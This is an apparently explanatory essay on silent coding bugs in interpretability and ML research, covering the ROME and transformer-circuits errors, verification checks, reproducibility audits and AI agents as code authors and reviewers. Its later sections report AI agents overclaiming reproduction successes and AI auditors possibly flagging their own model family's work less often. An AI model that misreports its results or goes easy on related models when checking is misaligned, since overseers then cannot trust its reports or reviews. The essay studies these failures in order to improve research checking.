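A researcher can check a grader's verdict on an airline agent by looking at whether the agent changed the right booking. Researchers have no comparable way to check an activation. If a probe for lies works best at layer 14 in one model and layer 20 in another, a researcher could attribute the difference to the models' sizes or training, and could explain the opposite result just as easily. The explanation would sound equally plausible if a bug had caused the difference.

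Anthropic ran into this problem in an influential 2021 paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied the attention heads of very small language models. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". The paper included a diagram showing which heads use which other heads' output.

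To measure each connection, the code multiplied several weight matrices and computed the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, it moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. This move doesn't change some quantities, such as the trace, but it can change the norm. Let *A* be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and *B* the one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Then *AB* is all zeros, so its norm is 0, while *BA* equals *A* and has a norm of 1.

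In a correction on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, explains that the faulty number responded very strongly to the connection that makes an induction head work and filtered out the others. The diagram therefore looked tidier than it should have and fit the paper's account well. The corrected diagram still shows the main connection, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another head as well. Olah writes that the bug affected only this diagram, although it changed the interpretation of one section "in some ways".

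Comparing the fast calculation with the slow one on a few small random matrices would have exposed the error in seconds, but nobody could see from the diagram that there was a reason to check.

### Edits that destroyed the model

A coding error produced a published finding about ROME, a method for changing a fact in a language model by altering one of its weight matrices. By early 2024, three groups had reported that a single edit could leave a model able to do little more than repeat one word. Researchers called such edits "disabling" and concluded that ROME could not change certain facts safely.

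Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found nothing in the mathematics to explain this, so they turned to the code. The published formula for the change in the weights *W* is

change = (*v* − *Wk*) × *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

Here *k* is a list of activations that represents the subject of the fact, *v* represents the new fact, and *C* is a fixed matrix. To make the edit work in many contexts, ROME averages *k* over several prompts with random text in front. The released code used this average in some places and the *k* from the plain prompt in others.

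The denominator behaves like the square of a length and stays well above zero when both sides use the same *k*, but it can come close to zero when they use different ones, which makes the change enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) independently found the same fault. In GPT-2 XL, the average denominator was 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for disabling ones. The worst disabling edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. With a consistent *k*, the worst perplexity was 71.

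Yang and colleagues also worked out why most edits were harmless. In nearly all the disabling edits to GPT-2 XL and a similar model, GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. The first token in these models has unusual activations, perhaps because it has no earlier tokens to draw on. Adding random text in front moves the subject out of that position, so the two versions of *k* were very different. Newer models such as Llama 3 put a start token before the prompt and avoided this kind of collapse, but they collapsed too when Yang and colleagues removed it.

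The bug barely showed up in the usual test of an editing method, which changes one fact at a time in a fresh copy of the model. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J and scored them out of 100 for success, carrying over to rephrased questions, and leaving other facts unchanged.

| How they made the edits | Released code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a fresh copy of the model | 89.3 | 92.2 |
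| One after another in the same model | 57.5 | 80.2 |

Correcting the code also revealed a real limitation. On the facts that had caused collapse in GPT-2 XL, the corrected edits no longer damaged the model, but only 5% of them took effect. The edits had stored each fact for prompts preceded by other text, and the test prompts had no such text. When Yang and colleagues added it, all the edits worked.

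Three groups had reached the same false conclusion, presumably because they all used the official code. Code written from the formula would not have shown the effect.

### No landmark result has fallen

Finding the bug in ROME overturned a claim about the limits of one method, but there seems to be no well-documented case in which finding a coding error overturned a major claim about how language models work.

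Some findings are likely correct. Olah notes that a number of researchers have reproduced the general results about induction heads. A bug in one team's library could not explain those reproductions.

For many other papers, the absence of a reported error is little evidence that the code is correct. ROME's bug was noticed because the edited models visibly broke, whereas Anthropic's faulty diagram looked better than the correct one. Bug reports for libraries also rarely list the papers that depended on the faulty version, so even a known error may never lead to a correction. Geoffrey Chang's protein structures were discredited when another laboratory published a contradictory one, but two different accounts of how a network does something can both remain accepted, because each may describe a part of it.

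### Checks that find bugs

Nobody knows what a model's activations should mean, but researchers know several relations that the activations must satisfy, exactly or up to rounding, in any correct program.

Teams that use a rewritten model can run the same text through it and the original to check that the outputs match. The activations may still differ, because merging a layer norm changes some of them without changing the output. If the analysis depends on the original activations, as it does when it uses an autoencoder trained on them, researchers also need to load the weights unaltered and compare the activations.

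A researcher can test patching code by replacing an activation with its own saved value, which must not change the output. If the output changes, the code is writing to a different place from where it reads, or the model contains randomness. But a hook that never writes anything also passes this test, so Dumas's library also checks that interventions affect the output.

A stricter test copies the activations for all tokens at one layer from one run into another. The later layers compute everything from these activations, so the model must produce exactly the output of the first run, and the measured effect must be 100%. The test requires two prompts with the same number of tokens.

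A researcher can detect padding errors by running a prompt alone, then in a batch with longer prompts, and comparing the results. The test for leaked answers in training code also works here. In most language models, changing the last word of a prompt must leave the activations for all earlier words unchanged.

None of these tests would catch a program that consistently reads and writes at layer 13 when the researcher wants layer 12. To catch that error, researchers need a model whose workings they already know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short human-written program into the weights of a working network. Its user knows what each layer does and can check whether patching identifies the right layer. InterpBench, a later collection, contains networks trained to carry out a chosen procedure in chosen parts, so their weights resemble those of ordinary models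 more than Tracr's do. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining models' predictions, includes tests on hand-built models for the same purpose.

A known mechanism in an ordinary model is a weaker test, because the "known" answer is a research result. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how the company wrote its own version of a method for tracing computations and tried it on GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

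Goodfire's method also found features that promote large numbers. But the most influential one favoured much the same numbers whatever the starting year, and promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that measuring each feature in isolation may explain this. A coding error or an incomplete earlier account could produce the same mismatch, and the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

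### Checks that find weak methods

Correct code can still apply a method that reveals little about the model. The standard control is to repeat the analysis on a model that has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, some methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps depended more on the edges in the picture than on what the classifier had learned.

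Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models of several sizes and on versions of these models with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well a language model could explain the features. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features play any part in what a trained model has learned to do.

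The result doesn't discredit every measure. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, made a similar comparison on one model. Features from the trained version were much better for picking out specific concepts and for removing a misleading association. Their explanation scores were only slightly higher, and on one test of targeted changes the random version scored better. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers think the finding is valid but partly due to how the explanations were produced and scored. Random networks also receive real text, so some of the text's patterns may carry over into the features.

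Replication can also expose weaknesses in a method that debugging would not fix. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main experiments on finding and controlling features, using public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results but still urge major caution about the claim that such features let people understand and control a model.

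| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the original model | Same outputs, and same activations if the weights are unaltered | Bug |
| Patch a run with its own activations | No change | Bug |
| Patch a whole layer from another run | The other run's output | Bug |
| Run a prompt alone and in a batch | Same activations | Bug |
| Analyse a model with a known mechanism | That mechanism | Bug or weak method |
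| Analyse a model with random weights | A much worse score | Weak method or measure |

The last row can also occasionally reveal a bug. If the trained and random models get scores that match to the last digit, the program probably analysed the same weights twice.

### Five bugs in one study

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, used many of these checks and published what went wrong. They studied why AI agents ask needless questions. For example, a user might say "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent would ask which draft, even though there was only one.

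The team had first chosen another fault, in which agents repeated questions that had already been answered. This happened in 45–67% of episodes across three models. Before looking inside the models, the researchers checked the scaffold and found that it never showed the agent its earlier questions. Once it did, the repetition disappeared in both models they retested. Without this check, they might have searched the activations for a cause that was in the scaffold.

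For the needless questions, they trained a probe to find a direction in the activations that separated asking from acting. Moving the activations along that direction turned 72–100% of the questions into actions across five model families. Random directions changed at most one case in 74, but the researchers tried those only with a milder version of the procedure. In the fairer comparison, which uses the milder version for both, the probe's direction still changed 12–20% of the questions in four families and 75% in the fifth.

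The experiment used pairs of prompts with the same instruction but different items in the workspace, so that a request was clear in one and ambiguous in the other. Checks stopped the program if a pair differed anywhere else, or if the text turned into different tokens when the model ran again for measurement. Another control used the activations at the last word of the instruction. These had to be identical within a pair because the workspace came after the instruction, so any probe that could tell them apart would have revealed a bug.

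The paper's introduction credits its blocking checks with catching five bugs. The appendix gives a more mixed account. Two of the five were crashes or memory failures, which nobody could have missed. The other three were silent:

- A rewritten copy of the model OLMo-3 lacked some of its attention weights. A check that different prompts must give different activations found identical ones. The researchers made this check blocking afterwards.
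- The program did not stop when the model finished its turn, so "d1" became "d1user" and counted as an error. This made the unedited model look worse and every edit look better. A comparison with the model's earlier behaviour exposed it, but that comparison was not a blocking check.
- The library had altered the activations before they reached a sparse autoencoder trained on raw values. A high reconstruction error, 8.65, prompted the researchers to investigate, and they found the cause by reading the code.

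Zavattari and colleagues write that the missing weights and the failure to stop would each have produced an unfounded conclusion. The autoencoder bug is the most instructive about checks, because fixing it lowered the measured error only to 8.58. The measure divided the error by the variation between prompts, which was tiny because the paired prompts were so alike, so the result would have been high with or without the bug. A different measure gave a relative error of 0.18 on the corrected activations. If the researchers had first tried the original measure on deliberately altered activations, they would have seen that it couldn't distinguish wrong activations from correct ones.

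Before submission, the team also had an outside AI model try to refute the paper, and it made six findings. Most of the resulting changes were to the study's design. For example, the researchers began choosing the layer for each intervention using only training examples, and they tested ten autoencoder features they had left out. Those ten were the only group whose effect they could distinguish from zero.

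The audit also found a gap in one of the blocking checks. The check confirmed that the saved text produced the same tokens each time, but the program had never stored the tokens that the model originally received. The researchers have since added them to the record, but the runs in the paper were done before this change.

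## Independent checks on a finished study

A team can run most of the checks described so far while its study is still under way. Once the study is finished, outsiders can rerun its code, compare the paper with the code, review the code for mistakes, or write new code from the paper's description. Rerunning the code usually takes the least work but also reveals the least. Writing new code can expose a mistake that nobody suspected, though it takes the most effort. These checks are meant for honest mistakes, not sabotage, because an author who sabotaged a study would also try to deceive the people checking it.

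### Rerunning the authors' code

A rerun repeats any bug in the original code, so it can only show whether the published files produce the published numbers, and often they don't. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five people separately rerun the main experiments from 36 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out that year, with help from AI coding tools. Of 1,463 results, 70.3% matched the paper, 12.5% came out different, 12.7% failed because something was missing or broken, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted materials.

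A published score counted as a match if it lay within

average of the five reruns ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the reruns, or within 1% of the average if that range was wider. This allows about three standard deviations either way. If the reruns average 80% with an *s* of 1 point, any published figure from 77% to 83% passes. A match can therefore hide a modest difference in procedure.

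Code can also contradict a paper even when the table it produces matches. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers before the STAI-X conference published them. One paper's authors gave instructions for assembling a table from saved results. In a later experiment, the agent followed those instructions in three runs and checked nothing else. In a run without instructions, it traced the numbers back to the supplied datasets and recalculated the table correctly. It then found that the code for generating those datasets used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

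A failed rerun can reveal a silent error. One of the programs that Wang and colleagues examined loaded a standard set of 10,000 test images and labelled them all as the same class. The model's loss was 8.898, worse than the 5.3 (ln 200) it would get by giving all 200 classes equal probability. With the correct labels, the loss was 2.288, close to the published 2.303. The program's developers had presumably arranged the images correctly on their own computers, so the bug affected anyone who reused the code but not the published result.

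Most failed checks are less informative. In the conference audit, 85 of the 133 checks produced no fresh output, and in 68 of those the agent found nothing the authors needed to explain or fix. The most common obstacle was a lack of time or computing power, since each check had only 30 minutes. Of the 48 checks that did produce output, three still required action from the authors.

### Comparing the paper with the code

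Comparing a paper with its code can reveal places where the program does something other than what the paper describes. For example, ROME's code mixed two versions of a list of activations where the formula had only one. This comparison doesn't require running anything, but it takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models for it.

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) built a test of how well models find discrepancies between a paper and its code. They collected 92 real discrepancies in 72 papers from users' complaints about published code and from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce the papers. They added 543 synthetic ones by having OpenAI's GPT-5 alter real code so that it no longer matched its paper. A discrepancy could be a step the code carries out differently, a step in the paper that the code lacks, or an important step in the code that the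 paper omits. In one real case, the paper described two unrestricted adjustment factors, but the code restricted both to the range from 0 to 1.

The two best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The models did worst on steps missing from the paper, because they had no sentence to check the code against. They also did worse on longer inputs, and most scored lowest on the newest papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training.

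When models did report a discrepancy, it was usually real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 20 papers and checked the reported discrepancies that matched none in their collection. Of these, 94% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% from GPT-5 were valid. A reported discrepancy is therefore worth following up, but a model's failure to find one is weak evidence that the paper and code agree.

SciCoQA leaves out plain bugs, which it defines as independent of a paper's scientific description. An indexing mistake in a function the paper never mentions would not count. The 46.7% therefore doesn't measure how well models find silent implementation errors in general.

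*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by dividing the work among several agents. Some start from the paper and look for each claim in the code. Others start from the code and look for each important step in the paper, so they can find steps the paper left out. The two groups then discuss vague passages, and a filter removes trivial differences. With the newer GPT-5.4, a single agent found 54 of the 92 real discrepancies (58.7%), while the divided system found 74 (80.4%) and processed only 7% more text. Telling the single agent to search in both directions raised the share it found to 64.1%.

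People had already found and reported the remaining 18 discrepancies. Nobody knows how well the system does on discrepancies that people tend to miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged whether the system's answers were correct, had also helped to validate and word the entries in the collection.

Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to help run a similar search on their 36 papers, and recorded 238 contradictions that related to 669 of the 1,463 results. One paper gave a learning rate of 0.0001, but its released code used 0.001. They warn that these findings are not error rates validated by people, and that only controlled comparisons could show whether a contradiction changed any number. When a paper and its code disagree, the code may have a bug, the paper may have a typo, or its authors may have released a different version of the code from the one they used for the experiments.

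### Reviewing the code

A code reviewer looks for mistakes even in steps the paper doesn't mention. The best evidence that code review works comes from the economics and political science project described earlier, whose reviewers found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers.

A small experiment suggests that the task is hard for a person with limited time. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a paper about an AI research system's project and gave eight scientists an hour to review the paper. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the project's full research records and an AI agent that could search them and rerun analyses.

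| | Paper and code only | With records and AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers in the first group found one planted error between them. The difference between the groups is large, but with four people in each, a couple of unusually able reviewers could account for part of it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the extra records. The planted errors were false statements in the paper about what the code had done, so the experiment tested how well reviewers compare claims with evidence more than how well they find bugs.

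A second experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* suggests that the research records help a checker find false claims. Queen and colleagues falsified 25 of 50 claims from a research report and asked an AI agent to identify the false ones. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of false claims the agent found with the share of its flagged claims that were false, and has a maximum of 1. The agent scored 0.965 with the research records and 0.268 with only the report.

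Review also has a blind spot for faults that arise between two reasonable pieces of code, like those in the HAL leaderboard.

### Writing new code

Reimplementation can reveal errors that a rerun repeats, because the second programmer starts from the description and has no reason to make the same typing mistake. But the result is often unclear. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). The other 93 may have had bugs or incomplete descriptions, or Raff's own code may have been wrong.

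Reimplementation has worked very well in materials science. Density functional theory calculates a material's properties from the behaviour of its electrons, and many groups have written their own programs for it. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 of these programs on crystals of 71 elements. It used the delta gauge, which measures the typical gap between two programs' curves of energy against volume for the same crystal. Most of the recent programs produced nearly identical curves, differing about as little as high-precision laboratory experiments do. Older methods agreed less well.

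Programs must run with fine enough settings to agree this closely. *Paper Highlight* (2016), from the Swedish supercomputing centre NSC, notes that the settings sometimes have to be very demanding. With coarser settings, two correct programs could disagree because of rounding and approximation, and a researcher might waste weeks looking for a bug that isn't there.

The best-known evidence against relying on separate programs comes from engineers who wanted to make software safer by running several versions at once and taking a majority vote. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on

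1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 input in 1,000,000.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. Each version was very reliable on its own, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict.

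In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later located the mistakes behind these failures. Some programmers had made similar mistakes, while others had made unrelated ones that caused trouble on the same difficult inputs. Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one hypothesis about the method, the independence of failures. A University of Washington computer science course slide titled *Probably not* describes the possible benefit of extra versions as additive, not multiplicative.

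The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Knight and Leveson's versions also agreed on almost every input, and the researchers found the shared failures only because they tested a million inputs. A comparison of 71 crystals could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The materials scientists also had an exact mathematical specification and probably benefited from years of comparing programs and correcting the differences.

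Agreement between reimplementations is evidence only about verification. The materials programs all solved the same approximate equations, so they would share any error in the approximation. Similarly, if a paper didn't say how to treat unreadable replies, two safety teams could both count them as refusals and get the same wrong refusal rate.

Suppose that in 10% of the cases where one team's code is wrong, the other team's code is wrong in the same way. If each team has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, both will be wrong in the same way about once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times as often as if their errors were independent. A second implementation still catches 90% of the errors that would otherwise go undetected, so it is well worth having, and it is becoming cheaper. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that people have begun using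 language models to write many implementations of one specification, which used to be too expensive for most purposes.

### Planting errors to measure a check

In 2000 Kambiz Salari and Patrick Knupp at Sandia National Laboratories used planted errors to measure how well the method of manufactured solutions tests programs that solve physical equations.

The method creates a test oracle by working backwards from a chosen answer. Suppose a program is meant to find a function *u* whose second derivative equals a given function *f*. The tester picks *u* = sin *x* and differentiates it twice to get *f* = −sin *x*. Given this *f* and the right boundary values, the program should return approximately sin *x*. The program works on a grid of points, which introduces some error, but the error should shrink at a known rate as the grid gets finer. For a typical scheme, halving the spacing between points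 should divide the error by four, for example from 0.04 to 0.01 to 0.0025. If the error only halves, or stops shrinking, the code probably contains a mistake. The parameter recovery test for statistical code uses the same idea.

In Salari and Knupp's blind test, one of them planted mistakes in a fluid-flow program and the other tested the altered versions without knowing what the mistakes were. One of the 21 cases contained no mistake. The tests exposed every mistake that kept the program from solving its equations correctly. The undetected mistakes did not affect the accuracy of the solution.

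This was a fair test of the method because the tester didn't know what the mistakes were. The unaltered version tested for false alarms, since a check that always raises an alarm would also find every planted error. A safety team could do the same by giving a reviewer several copies of its evaluation code, some with planted faults such as a reversed label or a grader that reads the wrong part of a reply. The number of planted errors limits what such a test can establish. If a reviewer finds all ten of ten planted errors, we can be 95% confident that their detection rate is at least about 74%, because a reviewer with a 74% rate would find all ten only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

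Planted errors are also often easier to find than natural ones. Samsonau tested scicode-lint, a tool that uses a small language model to search research code for 66 kinds of fault. On examples written for those 66 kinds, it was 97.7% accurate. It found 85% of the 148 faults planted in 50 new scripts, and 58% of its alarms there were correct. On code from published papers not used in its development, 54% of its alarms were correct, and nobody knows how many faults it missed.

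People had labelled another set of programs by hand for three kinds of data leakage. The tool found every case of leakage through data preparation, 18% of the cases caused by reusing test data, and none of the cases where training and test data overlapped. An overall detection rate would hide these differences.

The results on planted errors and published papers, unlike those on the hand-labelled programs, also depend heavily on one family of models. Claude models designed the search questions, planted the faults, confirmed that they were present and judged the tool's answers. If Claude misunderstands some kind of fault, the same mistake could affect all of these steps, and the test would not reveal it.

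### Estimating how many bugs remain

Researchers can also estimate the number of undiscovered bugs from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists mark some of the fish in a lake, release them and count how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose two people review the same code separately. The first finds 12 bugs, the second finds 10, and 6 bugs are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the 12 bugs on the first list, a detection rate of about one half. If that rate applies to all the bugs, the second reviewer's 10 are half of the total:

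total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different bugs, so about 4 remain. Because the numbers are so small, the standard error of this estimate is three or four bugs, even if the method's assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the reviewers' chances of finding a bug are independent, and this usually fails because some bugs are harder for everybody. Imagine code with 10 easy bugs that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 20 hard bugs that each finds 10% of the time. On average each reviewer finds 9 + 2 = 11 bugs. The expected overlap is 10 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 8.3, so the estimated total is about

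11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 14.6,

less than half of the 30 bugs in the code. Together the reviewers would have found about 14, so they would conclude that they had nearly finished while 16 bugs remained. Bugs that neither reviewer could ever find don't enter the estimate at all.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so it is best read as a rough minimum. If the reviewers divide the work between them, the estimate will be too high, because they will find fewer of the same bugs even if few bugs remain. Both reviewers should read all the code without discussing it with each other.

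### AI as author and checker

AI systems now write research code as well as check it. For example, Anthropic recently had Claude independently develop and test training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. Whether people can rely on such work depends partly on whether the AI tests its own code.

RECLAIM gave four AI agents 100 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce one chosen result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released the code, data and trained weights. When there was no code and the agent had to write it from the paper, the best success rate was 15%. In 63 of the 400 runs, the main fault was that the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. The failed runs used on average only 29% of their available computing time, so most of them had time for more checks.

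The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed to have reproduced 128 results, while a separate AI grader confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43, of which the grader confirmed 10 at most. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, underreported its success, claiming 19 results when the grader confirmed 27.

These figures provide little evidence about the most capable systems, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Claude Opus 5, using the authors' original files, succeeded 89% of the time on results that people had already reproduced for *ReproBridge*. The two percentages aren't comparable, since RECLAIM included papers that perhaps nobody could reproduce. In 76 of RECLAIM's runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number from the paper's. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for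 comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the agent, the paper or chance caused the difference. A failed reimplementation by an AI agent is therefore a reason to investigate a paper, but not yet evidence against it.

Wang and colleagues tried to make reproduction easier by having Opus 5 prepare a package for each paper, with repaired code, installation steps and a guide. Average success across four models rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. But later users of a package depend on the first agent's decisions, so their successes with the same package aren't independent confirmations. In one round of tests, 813 failures became successes and 136 successes became failures. Some of the new failures happened because a package contained a wrong choice.

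An AI checker can read far more than a person can. In the conference audit, the agent's findings led reviewers to raise 20 problems across ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, and only three were labelled as faults in the code itself. All ten teams updated their code. A human reviewer approved every complaint before the teams saw it, and later withdrew one because the supposedly missing calculation was in another file.

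The agent was also inconsistent. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on the same 39 results, it flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them for action. Without the authors' explanations of what their code could reproduce, the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27. The explanations prevented some unnecessary flags, but they also diverted the agent from the threshold error described above. An auditor could run the check once with the explanations and once without them, then examine any differences closely.

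### Reviewers from the same model family

Two models from one developer may have been trained in similar ways on much of the same text. A misunderstanding that leads one of them to write a bug may therefore lead the other to miss it. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had far less in common, and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

The most suggestive evidence comes from *ReproBridge*. Wang and colleagues had two AI auditors examine results that matched the published numbers, to see whether the agents had really measured them. The auditors looked for copied numbers, substituted measurements and wrong statistics, which include honest mistakes as well as cheating. One auditor was Claude and the other was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These are the counts for agents that worked from the authors' original files:

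| Model that did the work | Matching results | Flagged by Codex | Flagged by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

Claude raised 69% as many flags as Codex when auditing Gemini's work, but only 29% as many when auditing the work of the three Claude models combined, and none on Opus 5's work. Codex's additional flags are unlikely to be mostly false alarms. Two people checked 818 results from eight of the papers and found 779 valid and 39 invalid. Each auditor had wrongly flagged only 4 of the valid results, while Codex had caught 31 of the invalid ones and Claude 24.

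However, the study wasn't designed to test whether a reviewer is lenient towards models from its own family. Relative to Codex, Claude flagged Sonnet 4.6's work almost as often as Gemini's. The low counts are for the two newer Claude models, which may have made the kinds of faults that Claude finds hard to detect in any model's work. The study also included no work by OpenAI models, so it can't show whether Codex would have been lenient towards its own family.

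Other evidence is mixed. GPT-5 found 70% of SciCoQA's synthetic discrepancies, a disproportionately high score, and having created them itself seems to have helped. But it planted those errors deliberately, so the score may not show how well a model finds its own unintended mistakes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also suspect that the model they used as a judge favoured its own answers. Otterson's comparison of critics from two companies, described earlier, didn't settle the question because some replies were cut off and it covered few programs.

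A direct test would need models from two families, A and B, to write code for the same tasks, and people to identify the natural mistakes in it. Each family would then review all the code. If *m*(A, B) is the share of B's mistakes that A misses, the same-family effect is

½ × [*m*(A, A) + *m*(B, B) − *m*(A, B) − *m*(B, A)].

Suppose model family A misses 40% of its own mistakes and 30% of family B's, while B misses 35% of its own and 25% of A's. The same-family effect is ½ × (40 + 35 − 30 − 25), or 10 percentage points. The subtraction cancels any general difference in the reviewers' skill or in how hard each family's mistakes are to find. *ReproBridge* supplies only half of this comparison. Until someone runs the whole test, a team whose code came from one model can reasonably treat a related model's review as useful but not independent, and add a human reviewer or a model from another family.

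## Why errors survive publication and what would correct them

Few studies receive an independent check, so researchers' own debugging is often the only protection against silent errors. They reread their code when a result looks strange, often until they find a mistake, but start writing the paper when the result looks right. This selective debugging lets errors that produce plausible results through much more easily than errors that produce strange ones.

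Suppose the programs in some field contain 20 decisive bugs, each large enough to determine a study's conclusion. Ten push the result towards what researchers expect and ten push it away. If researchers catch 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, the number of surviving bugs is

10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 8 + 2 = 10,

and eight of the ten favour the expected result. The original mistakes were evenly balanced, but the checking was not. Extra effort spent only on surprising results would make the imbalance worse. If researchers caught all ten of the bugs that oppose their expectations, the eight survivors would all point the same way, and readers might take them for independent confirmation. Catching 80% of both groups would leave two on each side.

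### Evidence from physics

The best-known account of this habit is *Cargo Cult Science*, a speech the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology's 1974 graduation. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron and got a value slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements rose gradually, because physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it, while those who got a closer one "didn't look so hard".

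The published values fit this story only loosely. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper that reanalyses Millikan's data, lists several of them in zeptocoulombs (billionths of a trillionth of a coulomb). Millikan's 1913 value was 159.2, more than 14 standard errors below the modern value of 160.22. Later papers gave 159.24 in 1928, 159.88 in 1929 and 160.31 in 1931. The values rise, but after 1928 they take only three years to pass the modern one. It is also impossible to tell from the values what anyone did on seeing an unwelcome result.

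In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman compared published measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, with the averages that physicists accepted at the time of each measurement and with those accepted in 2004. Their measure of total misfit should be about 83 if the measurements scatter as their error bars predict. It was 131 against the older averages and 250 against the 2004 ones, so the measurements agreed better with what physicists already believed than with the later, more precise values. Klein and Roodman don't treat this as proof, because they selected the four quantities themselves and because laboratories that share a faulty technique would also agree with one another. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* comes to a similar view of the speed of light, where the bias is clear when the measurements are graphed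 but its mechanism is hard to identify.

### An experiment on job applicants

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested selective debugging directly, using a programming task for people applying for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six real trials in which teaching matched to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then analysed data from an invented trial, in which the number 99 stood for a missing score. The documentation mentioned this, but anyone who overlooked it would treat 99 as a real score. The same kind of error caused couples who left a study to be recorded as divorced.

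Ferman and Finamor built two versions of the data and assigned them to applicants at random. In one, applicants who forgot to remove the 99s found that the teaching raised scores, as expected. In the other, the same mistake made the teaching appear harmful. The correct estimate was about zero in both.

Among applicants who could run the required analysis, 7.8% caught the error when it gave the expected result. An unexpected result raised this by about 1.4 percentage points, to 9.2%, which is the "almost 20%" increase in the paper's summary. The evidence for the difference is borderline (*p* = 0.051 in a two-sided test), and most of its precision comes from a comparison that Ferman and Finamor thought of after collecting the data. More skilled applicants caught more errors but showed no sign of being less biased.

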